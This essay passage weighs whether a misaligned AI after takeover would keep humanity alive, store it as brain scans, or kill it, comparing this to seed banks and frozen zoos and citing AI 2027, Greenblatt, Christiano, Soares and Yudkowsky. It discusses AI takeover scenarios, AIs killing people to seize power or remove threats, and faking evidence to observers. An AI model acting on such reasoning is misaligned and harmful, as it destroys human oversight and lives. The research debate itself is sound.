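Much of this resembles what people have done to other species. A growing economy takes over the habitat, samples go into storage, and the new owners breed an altered version that suits them. But the memory bank would preserve what a person had learned, which no biobank of frozen cells can do. It could also avoid the sampling problem that ended the bucardo's chances of recovery, since the robots have billions of people to sample. The robots would have to work quickly, because brains start to decay soon after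 death.

By 2035 in the story, nobody has revived any of the stored people. Consensus-1 can design and grow human-like creatures, so it could presumably grow humans from their genomes too, but it has not found a reason to. The team that cloned the bucardo, by contrast, wanted a living animal but could not keep one alive.

*AI 2027* leaves room for other outcomes. According to one footnote, "arguably" only a few people died, because of the scans. According to another, if the Earth were special to Agent-4, the AI could preserve it and get materials from Mercury and the asteroids instead. The authors also said, in discussions with readers, that it was quite plausible that such an AI would care enough about living people to keep almost all of them alive, though in strange and powerless lives.

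### How the authors' dates have moved

*AI 2027* describes one possible future in detail and says its forecasts become substantially more uncertain after 2026. It draws on a great deal of research for the years up to 2027. The memory bank appears in two sentences at the very end, with no probability attached, so it is an illustration of what might follow a takeover.

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match human abilities, though their median dates were somewhat later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%.

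Other evidence had already begun to move the forecast dates earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In the scenario, this happens in August 2027. Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They read it as implying that AI is already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the scenario.

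The authors have therefore returned to roughly their original date. This makes preventing a takeover more urgent, but it is not evidence about whether an AI would store people afterwards.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He gave a 25% chance of human extinction and expected about 50% of people to die, averaging over many possible outcomes that range from almost nobody dying to everybody dying.

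The chance of extinction is roughly the sum of three guesses:

| Cause | Chance that it leads to extinction |
|---|---|
| The AI's industry expands and makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% |
| The AI kills people to take power or keep it | 5% |
| The AI wants people dead, or wants to change them in ways as bad as death | 4% |

In the other 75% of cases he expected about 35% of people to die, which gives the overall figure:

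25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. Readers can easily use the arithmetic to find which guess they disagree with, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

His figures also depend on how he counts stored people. He counts people as alive if they agree to become uploads or would be content with it after thinking it over, and as dead if the AI scans them without consent and they would not accept it even on reflection. By his definition, humanity could therefore avoid extinction with no human bodies left, if the uploads were willing. A conservationist applying the standard used for animals would say that such a world had no living population of humans.

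In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 35% that rapid industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity or does something as bad to them, up from about 25% for a similar outcome in the post. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%, and said that much of his change of view came from uncertainty over what counts as extinction.

### What each form of survival would cost

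Industrial expansion is the largest source of extinction risk in these estimates. Greenblatt thinks an AI with full power and no motive to spare people would kill them as a by-product of its growth, for example by heating the planet until the oceans boil. But he thinks sparing them would take extremely few resources, and he ranks the ways of doing it by how many resources each would take. The table shows his ranking beside the forms in which people keep other species. The paused uploads in the table come from a comment on his post, and the genomes come from *AI 2027*.

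| What the AI keeps | Cost, as a share of all the resources it could eventually reach | Nearest form for other species |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth, with people living on it | Probably under one billionth | Wild population |
| People in shelters, on a ruined Earth | Less than keeping the Earth | Captive population |
| Running uploads only | Perhaps one trillionth | None |
| Paused uploads | Less than running ones | Seeds or frozen embryos |
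| Genomes only | No estimate | Sequence file |

In both cases the cheaper forms preserve less, but the costs arise differently. A zoo pays every year to keep its animals, so freezing can save it a lot of money.

In Greenblatt's account, an AI that kept humans alive would lose mainly time at the start. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets out later can reach fewer of them. Building shelters and moving people into them would probably delay it by less than a month. Leaving the Earth intact and expanding mostly in space would probably take less than a year longer than using up the planet. Scanning everyone would also delay the AI, because robots would have to collect people before they died, and Greenblatt thought this delay comparable to the one for shelters. Once the AI had spread, it could give the survivors a whole star with negligible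 further loss.

If this is right, an AI that wanted to keep people at all would save few resources by storing scans of them instead of keeping them alive in shelters. Zoos turn to frozen storage because they are short of room and money, but those limits would matter much less to an AI with the resources of many galaxies.

Several readers disputed the claim that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. One pointed out that a billionth of what the AI could reach might still be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An AI that only slightly preferred having humans around would choose the galaxy over the Earth. Another reader estimated what the AI would give up by supporting one person in minimal comfort, which might take 8 tonnes of matter. If the AI turned that matter into the best computer that physics might allow, the computer could do about 10³⁹ operations in one second,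 as many as all existing computers could do in roughly 3 billion years. This reader concluded that only uploads had any chance of surviving.

Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI willing to use a tiny fraction of its resources on people, however much it acquired. He agreed that an AI might instead weigh using each galaxy for people against the best alternative use, and that people would then lose out. The dispute matters for storage because the second kind of AI has a strong reason to prefer the form that uses the fewest resources. Using a trillionth of its resources on people instead of a billionth would free most of a galaxy for other uses.

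### Backups for sale

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them if someone else offered it something in return. It could make such a trade with aliens it met while expanding. It could also trade with distant civilisations it never contacted, if each side worked out what the other would want and acted as though they had made a deal. Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 75% that trade would give an AI enough incentive to keep humans alive, provided that the AI cared about such deals and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

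Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks a takeover would very probably kill everyone, answered on Twitter, and a commenter copied his reply beneath the post. He summarised this part of the argument as saying that an AI might back up humans and sell the backups to aliens. He thought this too specific to deserve a probability above 50%, and he expected most versions of it to involve something most people would call death. For instance, the AI might sell several copies of the same person, or the buyer might leave a copy unused for billions of years or distort the mind before starting it. Soares accepted that some such sale could happen, but he didn't think every warning that a takeover would kill people needed a caveat about it.

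Another reader argued that an AI hoping to trade would do best to store people as data, because when it had to decide, it would not yet know which buyers existed or what they wanted. It could offer stored minds to the widest range of buyers, and rebuild the solar system later for any who wanted people living on a planet. Some buyers might prefer an untouched copy to a population that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. Frozen cells have the same advantage over captive animals, since captivity does not change them.

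Greenblatt thought the buyers were more likely to care about what people wanted. He said it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something most people regard as close to death, especially when keeping them physically alive cost so little more.

*epistle to the successor*, a letter addressed to a future AI, makes an economic case for leaving people and their ecosystem alive. An AI that keeps them can still discover a use for them later. If it destroyed the ecosystem, it might be able to resurrect it, but this would probably take a lot of resources, perhaps more than preserving it would have. The history of biobanks supports this argument. ICARDA's crop collection was slow to rebuild even from good seed, and nobody has rebuilt a whole ecosystem from stored samples. A superintelligent AI would do this faster. The argument is weaker against an AI that expects to sell uploads, because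 a buyer who wanted only minds would not need an ecosystem.

### Minds that nobody runs

A further objection was that the AI might never run the uploads. It could leave them paused until it had a reason to run them, such as meeting an alien AI that values biological minds. The commenter who raised this thought such a meeting so unlikely that the paused people would effectively be dead, and added that paused uploads use fewer resources than running ones.

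Greenblatt agreed that an upload nobody ever runs counts as a death. But he expected an AI that had made uploads and had "literally any motive to run them" to run some, because doing so would take very few resources on a cosmic scale.

Animals are easier to store than to revive, whereas uploads would be hard to scan but would need only a computer to start. The failures with the northern white rhino and the po'ouli are therefore poor evidence that an AI would leave its scans unused. Seeds are a closer comparison because they are easy to grow, yet most stay in the freezer until somebody has a use for the plants.

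Greenblatt's answer is weakest on motive, because an AI could have a reason to store people without having a reason to run them. An AI that kept scans for study might only examine the files, much as scientists use the Frozen Zoo's cells mainly for research. One that kept them for sale might leave them paused if buyers wanted untouched copies. Greenblatt also allowed that an AI might never act on a very small priority, just as human organisations seldom act on theirs, though he thought this unlikely. An AI that ran some uploads might still leave billions of others paused.

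The AI could also satisfy whatever interest it had in people with a substitute, which one reader compared to giving somebody a plush toy instead of a pet. In *AI 2027*, the AI has a drive that human-like approval satisfies, and it engineers creatures to provide that approval. With those creatures in its offices, it has one less reason to revive anybody from the memory bank.

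## Whether human conservation is evidence about an AI's motives

Nobody can observe a superintelligent AI's motives before it exists, so people guessing how one would treat humanity often look at how humans treat weaker species. That comparison can support opposite conclusions. People protect rhinos and ferrets that they could easily wipe out, so an AI might protect people. But people also freeze cells from species whose habitat they have taken and seldom bring those species back, so an AI might do the same to humanity.

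### Two arguments from one record

Most writers make the comparison in a sentence or two. The numbered premises here are a reconstruction of what each version needs, and later points without a named writer are likewise inferences from the conservation cases. The hopeful version runs:

1. People have far more power than any other species and could let most of them die out.
2. Even so, people spend money and effort on keeping some weaker species alive.
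3. A misaligned AI that took over would stand in roughly the same relation to people.
4. So such an AI might keep people alive.

The bleak version makes the same comparison but starts from biobanks:

1. People take over the habitats of other species and keep some of those species as seeds or frozen samples.
2. They seldom turn the samples back into living populations.
3. A misaligned AI that took over would stand in roughly the same relation to people.
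4. So such an AI would store people as genomes and brain scans and seldom revive them.

The hopeful conclusion is only that an AI might spare people, and one example of a powerful creature protecting weaker ones is enough to show that this is possible. The bleak conclusion is a prediction that an AI would leave its samples in storage, and it holds only if the AI would have the same reasons as people for doing so.

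The bleak version also overstates how much people store. The Frozen Zoo has living cells from only 5% of threatened mammal, bird, reptile and amphibian species. An AI that closely followed the human example might well keep nothing of humanity.

### A drive that humans happen to have

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a rush to build superintelligence would most likely end in human extinction. In the book's online resources, they respond to the hope that AI would take care of us, under the heading *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*.

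Their main reply is that an AI would probably not share the human wish to preserve nature. They expect it to end up with strange and complicated desires, and they regard conservation as one of many odd drives that humans happened to acquire. They cite "AI psychosis", in which chatbots feed users' delusions, as early evidence that AIs do not simply want what people want.

They then suppose that an AI somehow did acquire the drive, and look at how it works in people. They set aside the many cases in which people sacrifice a species for some other goal, because better technology might let people have both. People are still selective about what they save, campaigning for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog died out in obscurity. Many would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about half a million children a year.

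Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae cause extreme pain as they eat their way out. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that most people would keep these flies exactly as they are if technology let them make the larvae inject an anaesthetic or feed on plants instead. An AI with a similar drive might want to edit people too, for example by breeding humans without music or loneliness. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people would flourish only under an AI that cared about human flourishing in particular.

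The conservation cases mostly support the claim that people conserve selectively. Researchers have worked out how to freeze papaya and coconut but have neglected dipterocarp trees. Conservationists in Hawaii are trying to suppress mosquitoes to save honeycreepers. Colossal gave its wolves white coats, although dire wolves may not have been white. But zoos spent decades breeding *Partula* tree snails, which have little popular appeal, so some people value a species simply because it exists.

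The history of conservation also suggests that intelligence alone does not produce the drive to conserve other species. People were exterminating species long before they organised to save any. The people who weakened the US Endangered Species Act this year were as intelligent as those who wrote it.

### How little concern might be enough

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, disagrees with Soares about how much an AI would need to care about humans to keep them alive. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice* (2024) reproduces much of their exchange. Christiano objects to the claim that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, though he put the chance that it would kill billions of people at about 50%.

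Commenting on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, a range similar to Greenblatt's estimates. Because the gain would be so small, the AI's decision would depend on whether it had even a faint preference about people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on goals such as protecting the environment or showing respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

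By this measure, people spend lavishly on conservation. The $200 million that Re:wild and the Bezos Earth Fund committed in August is about two millionths of one year's world output, or two million times Christiano's threshold. Yet it covers only 100 species, and the Red List classes more than 49,000 as threatened. People care about species far more than his argument requires, but they still lose them because saving a species is expensive by human standards. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether saving people would take so little of an AI's resources.

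It also requires a reason to expect any concern. Christiano defines kindness as caring, at least slightly, about what existing weaker beings want. Humans are the only example of a highly intelligent mind, and he thinks they would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on kindness. He finds it odd to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind.

In Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky answers that human kindness came from about ten accidents of human history, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. *Niceness is unnatural* similarly argues that human kindness has many particular details, which a very different mind would fill in differently. Christiano counters that if many separate accidents can each make a mind kinder, other minds will probably have some of their own. He adds that humans are less likely to be an extreme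 case, because the effects of many causes tend to average out.

He also considers the objection that people have singled out a trait they happen to have, like a marksman who paints the target around the bullet hole. The objection would be fair against someone who expected AIs to enjoy art because humans do. But any species, whatever its traits, would wonder whether a powerful AI it built would spare it.

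The objection Christiano found most persuasive is that evolution shaped human kindness while people were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become more intelligent. If kindness were a serious handicap during that training, it would eventually disappear. Christiano did not think it had to be a handicap, since developers reward AIs for treating people well.

Soares replied that humans are not kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same money could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. People who care about weaker beings usually have views on what those beings should become, and he expected an AI's views to differ from theirs. Christiano answered that ordinary people would try something else if they found that the creatures hated their help. After the discussion, Soares was somewhat more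 inclined to think that an AI might keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them. He gave that argument a weight of at least one in a thousand.

In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also put digitised brains in a simulated world and leave them alone, so that whoever first mastered that world could rule it until the stars died out. They offer these as illustrations. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* (If Anyone Builds It), they predict that an AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone.

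Oliver Habryka, another participant, doubted that kindness would survive an AI's own reflection. People once worried about the wishes of spirits thought to make plants grow, and stopped when they no longer believed in them. An AI that understood minds much better might likewise decide that "what humans want" was a confused idea. Christiano and Greenblatt doubted that similar reflection would lead humans to give up their concern for existing people.

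Soares thought the disagreement might depend on whether caring about others on their own terms is a simple attitude that many minds would reach, or a narrow one that humans happen to have. Conservation provides little evidence on this question, because the ferret programme's managers choose which animals mate and where they live, and judge success by human standards.

### Learning concern from human writing

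An AI might also get some concern for people from its training. In a reply to the 2024 post, Roger Dearnaley argued that language models learn to imitate the people whose writing they train on, so by default they should start out about as kind as humans, who are kind enough to create nature reserves. Further training could make them more or less kind. Rewards for being helpful and harmless seem to make them kinder, while rewards for many other goals could encourage them to seek power.

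*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing might leave an AI with about as much concern for humanity as people might have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. If people found such a civilisation, they probably would not let it die out when saving it was safe and took very few resources.

Critics say this confuses a model's writing with its motives. One reader replied to Dearnaley that a chatbot may write a kind sentence without the thinking that would lead a person to write it. Soares accepted that language models understand a good deal about human values, but said the worry had always been that an AI would understand them without caring about them. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AIs adopt goals just because they read about them, since an AI that did so indiscriminately would care about hell as much as heaven. They suspect that adopting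 goals this way is a human habit related to peer pressure.

If Dearnaley is right, though, human conservation could influence an AI's motives as well as being one example of what a powerful mind might do. AIs that acquire their values partly from human writing could acquire an interest in conservation directly. They could also acquire worse values from the same writing. A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* pointed to extinct species and the treatment of indigenous peoples, and asked why AIs trained on human data would do any better. Another replied that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humanity alive.

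### Sparing one's makers as a precaution

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them for its own reasons. Killing them is irreversible, and they might turn out to be useful. An AI that expected to meet alien civilisations, or AIs built by aliens, also could not know how they would judge it. They might see it as patient and trustworthy if it had kept its human makers alive, but might refuse to deal with it, or attack it, if it had exterminated them.

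Chakrabarti (2025), whose letter to a future AI also made the economic case for leaving the Earth's ecosystem alone, adds two reasons. The AI might be living in a simulation that tests how it treats humans. It will probably also create its own AIs, and would be safer if they followed a norm against destroying their creators.

The strength of these reasons depends on how the AI makes decisions. If it considers only the effects of its own actions, it will spare people as long as it expects some benefit. It has a stronger motive if it believes that similar AIs elsewhere decide in the same way, because it would then expect them to spare their makers if it spared its own, and it might prefer a universe full of AIs that do so.

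One writer who defends the argument also lists its weaknesses:

- People may matter no more to superintelligences negotiating with each other than honeybees have mattered to humans for most of history.
- The AI may see people as a threat, because they could build a rival AI or side with an alien one.
- Distant observers could not easily check how people were doing, so the AI might find it cheaper to kill them and fake the evidence.
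- Survival on these terms might be miserable, or merely delay extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares have also suggested that advanced AIs might inspect each other's minds, and so would not need to judge one another by such signals. The same writer replies that an AI might refuse to let a stranger inspect its mind, because the stranger could exploit what it found.

Kurt Benirschke also wanted to keep options open when he began freezing cells without a use in mind. A freezer keeps many options open with few resources, so this motive would give an AI about as much reason to store people as to let them live. Concern for its reputation would favour a living population only if the AI expected observers to care whether people were alive or stored.

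### Mercy by symmetry

*Moral patienthood* quotes the philanthropic priorities of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety. They include moral initiatives that "by symmetry, might increase humanity's chances of being treated well" by AI that people no longer control. His examples include mercy towards other species and freedom for individuals and territories. An episode of the podcast Manifold with Tallinn as guest opens with the fear that AI with no need for humans could be as bad for them as humans were for the species they drove extinct.

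The quoted passage does not explain how mercy to animals would affect an AI, and it is hard to see why a misaligned AI would reward people for it. *Moral patienthood* suggests a more plausible route, in which an AI that learned during training to care about all sentient beings would probably still care about people after it became far more intelligent than they are. The essay proposes looking for such concern in how AIs handle questions about animals, such as a request for a chicken recipe, where the user's wishes conflict with the chicken's interests.

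Kindness to animals could then help people if it influenced what developers taught their AIs, or what the AIs picked up from human writing. But general concern for living things might not favour humans. Yudkowsky and Soares also list the possibility of an AI that values all life forms almost equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

Tallinn's priorities help guide the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which evaluates applications for him and other donors. Its 2026 recommendations include $457,000 for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and $111,000 for the Earth Species Project, which studies animal communication. Together these are less than 1% of the $63.64 million expected from the round, and it is unclear from the list whether the symmetry argument influenced them.

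### Want of means or want of will

The bleak version depends on why people leave species in storage. Some of the reasons are technical problems, most of which an AI able to take over the world would probably not share. The table lists the different kinds of reasons.

| What people have stored | Main reason they have not restored it | Would this stop a far more capable AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Po'ouli cells | Nobody can turn them into a bird | Probably not |
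| Bucardo cells | The clone died, the money ran out, and nobody had sampled a male | Only if it had also sampled too few individuals |
| Most of the seeds in Svalbard | The home genebanks still have working copies | No, if no people were left alive elsewhere |
| Seeds of wild plants from land that is now farmed | People prefer to use the land for farming | Yes, if it wanted the space for something else |
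| Smallpox virus | People are afraid of it | Yes, if it saw people as a threat |

Lack of money is harder to classify. Scientists who had tried to clone endangered animals mostly blamed a shortage of funds. People with money wanted other things more, but some people may still have wanted the animals back. If revival took almost none of an AI's resources, a wish too weak to make people fund a cloning project might be enough.

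*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly argues that the species people still lose are mostly those that are hard to save, because people struggle to notice the damage, coordinate a rescue, or put up with the harm a species does to human activities. A superintelligent AI should find all of this much easier.

A reader countered with a comparison that Yudkowsky uses. If an AI built a shell of solar collectors around the sun, leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about as small a share of its energy as a few dollars are of a billionaire's wealth. Yet billionaires do not give a few dollars to everyone who wants them. The reply was that humanity as a whole is a far more conspicuous cause than one stranger, and that philanthropists do pay for some causes. The reader had already mentioned one, Jeff Bezos's recovery of Apollo 11's rocket engines from the seabed for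 a museum. But people who benefit from such a gift do not choose what they get, and an AI's gift to humanity might be storage space for brain scans.

Smallpox is the clearest case of something people have preserved and could bring back, but don't want to. After eradicating the disease, governments kept live virus in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and scientists could easily grow more. An AI could similarly store people without wanting to revive them. Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that an AI would find it easier to kill them than to watch them indefinitely. If the AI had scanned them first, the risk that they would build another superintelligence would also be a reason not to revive them.

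People can also stop wanting to revive something when they have a good substitute. This is why some ecologists preferred helping another subspecies of Spanish ibex settle in the Pyrenees over cloning the bucardo.

The people in charge of stored material can also change their minds. Breeders passed over the stallion Kuporovitch while he was alive, but his first clone was born 22 years after he died. There are therefore some good examples of people storing a species with no wish to revive it, but the human record does not show that whoever stores a species will usually leave it in storage.

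### Different people clear the land and store the species

People who bank species are seldom the ones who destroy their habitats, and many of them campaign against the destruction. Farmers and governments poisoned the prairie dogs that black-footed ferrets eat, while a zoo in San Diego froze cells from a ferret named Willa. When a species loses its habitat but its cells or seeds are banked, it is usually because conservationists partly lost a conflict. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, a single AI system both covers the planet with factories and fills the memory bank.

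An AI acting alone would have nobody to overrule it. If it valued living people even slightly, it could take that into account before destroying their surroundings. If it still destroyed those surroundings and stored the people, its reason for storing them would probably be something else, such as research or trade. The US government is a partial human parallel, since it arranged for Colossal to store samples shortly before it weakened habitat protection.

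Human conservation would be a better guide if several AIs shared power. One might take over the land while another, which cared a little about people, saved what it could. Eli Tyre, replying to the 2024 post, feared that competition between AIs would eliminate such slight concern over many generations. Greenblatt answered that an AI could concentrate on staying competitive and act on its concern later. He accepted that in an all-out race, with the oceans boiling, an AI that gave people only a millionth or a billionth of its concern might be unable to spare the resources to save them.

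### Species and individuals

Conservationists count a species as saved if it has a secure breeding population, although every animal in it will die. This would be a very low standard for people. An AI that adopted Smith and colleagues' minimum for a captive population could keep 1,900 people, let more than eight billion die, and count humanity as saved.

A comment on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a method that would take even fewer resources. The AI could keep only genetic data and internet archives, then restart humanity at a more convenient time, with AIs posing as the first human society. These stand-ins would give the new humans a culture to learn from, which no biobank can give a songbird. This would preserve humanity's future but, as the commenter acknowledges, kill everyone now alive, which most people would care about a great deal.

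Christiano argues that people care a little about individual cows getting what they want. Frozen zoos and seed banks are poor evidence for this, because they exist to preserve species and varieties rather than individuals. Animal welfare laws and rescue shelters are better evidence, but factory farms are strong evidence that people often put other interests ahead of that concern. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that farm animals suffer as a by-product of being useful, and that a mature superintelligence would have no comparable use for people. If so, factory farming may not be a precedent for how an AI would treat people.

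Brain scans would come closer to preserving individuals, but people disagree about whether a scan would be enough. In a discussion of freezing brains after death, one reader saw no reason to value a copy with the same memories more than a twin.

### A species that can say what it wants

People could tell an AI what they want, whereas conservationists have to guess what a rhino or a crow needs, and nobody could ask Celia whether she wanted to be cloned. Christiano relies on this difference when he imagines humans meeting a weaker species that can communicate clearly and has preferences about as consistent as human ones. He thinks that if the humans had no reason to kill these creatures and cared about them slightly, they would learn that the creatures did not want to die, and would leave them alive.

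Chakrabarti wrote a letter asking in advance that any AI that believes it shares human values hold long discussions with a representative group of people before it decides to replace humanity. Soares thinks asking people would not be enough, because their wishes are inconsistent and they might agree to every step in a series of changes whose result they would have refused at the start.

Being able to speak helps most when the stronger party wants to help but does not know how, and much less when it is indifferent. Colonised peoples could say what they wanted, and colonisers often took their land anyway. That history may be better evidence about an AI's motives than seed banks or frozen zoos, although the comparison is imperfect because colonisers often wanted people's labour as well as their land.

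People would also lose this advantage once they were in storage. A paused brain scan cannot object to its treatment or ask to be run. An AI that wanted to know what the stored people preferred would need to have asked them before the scan, or to run them to find out.
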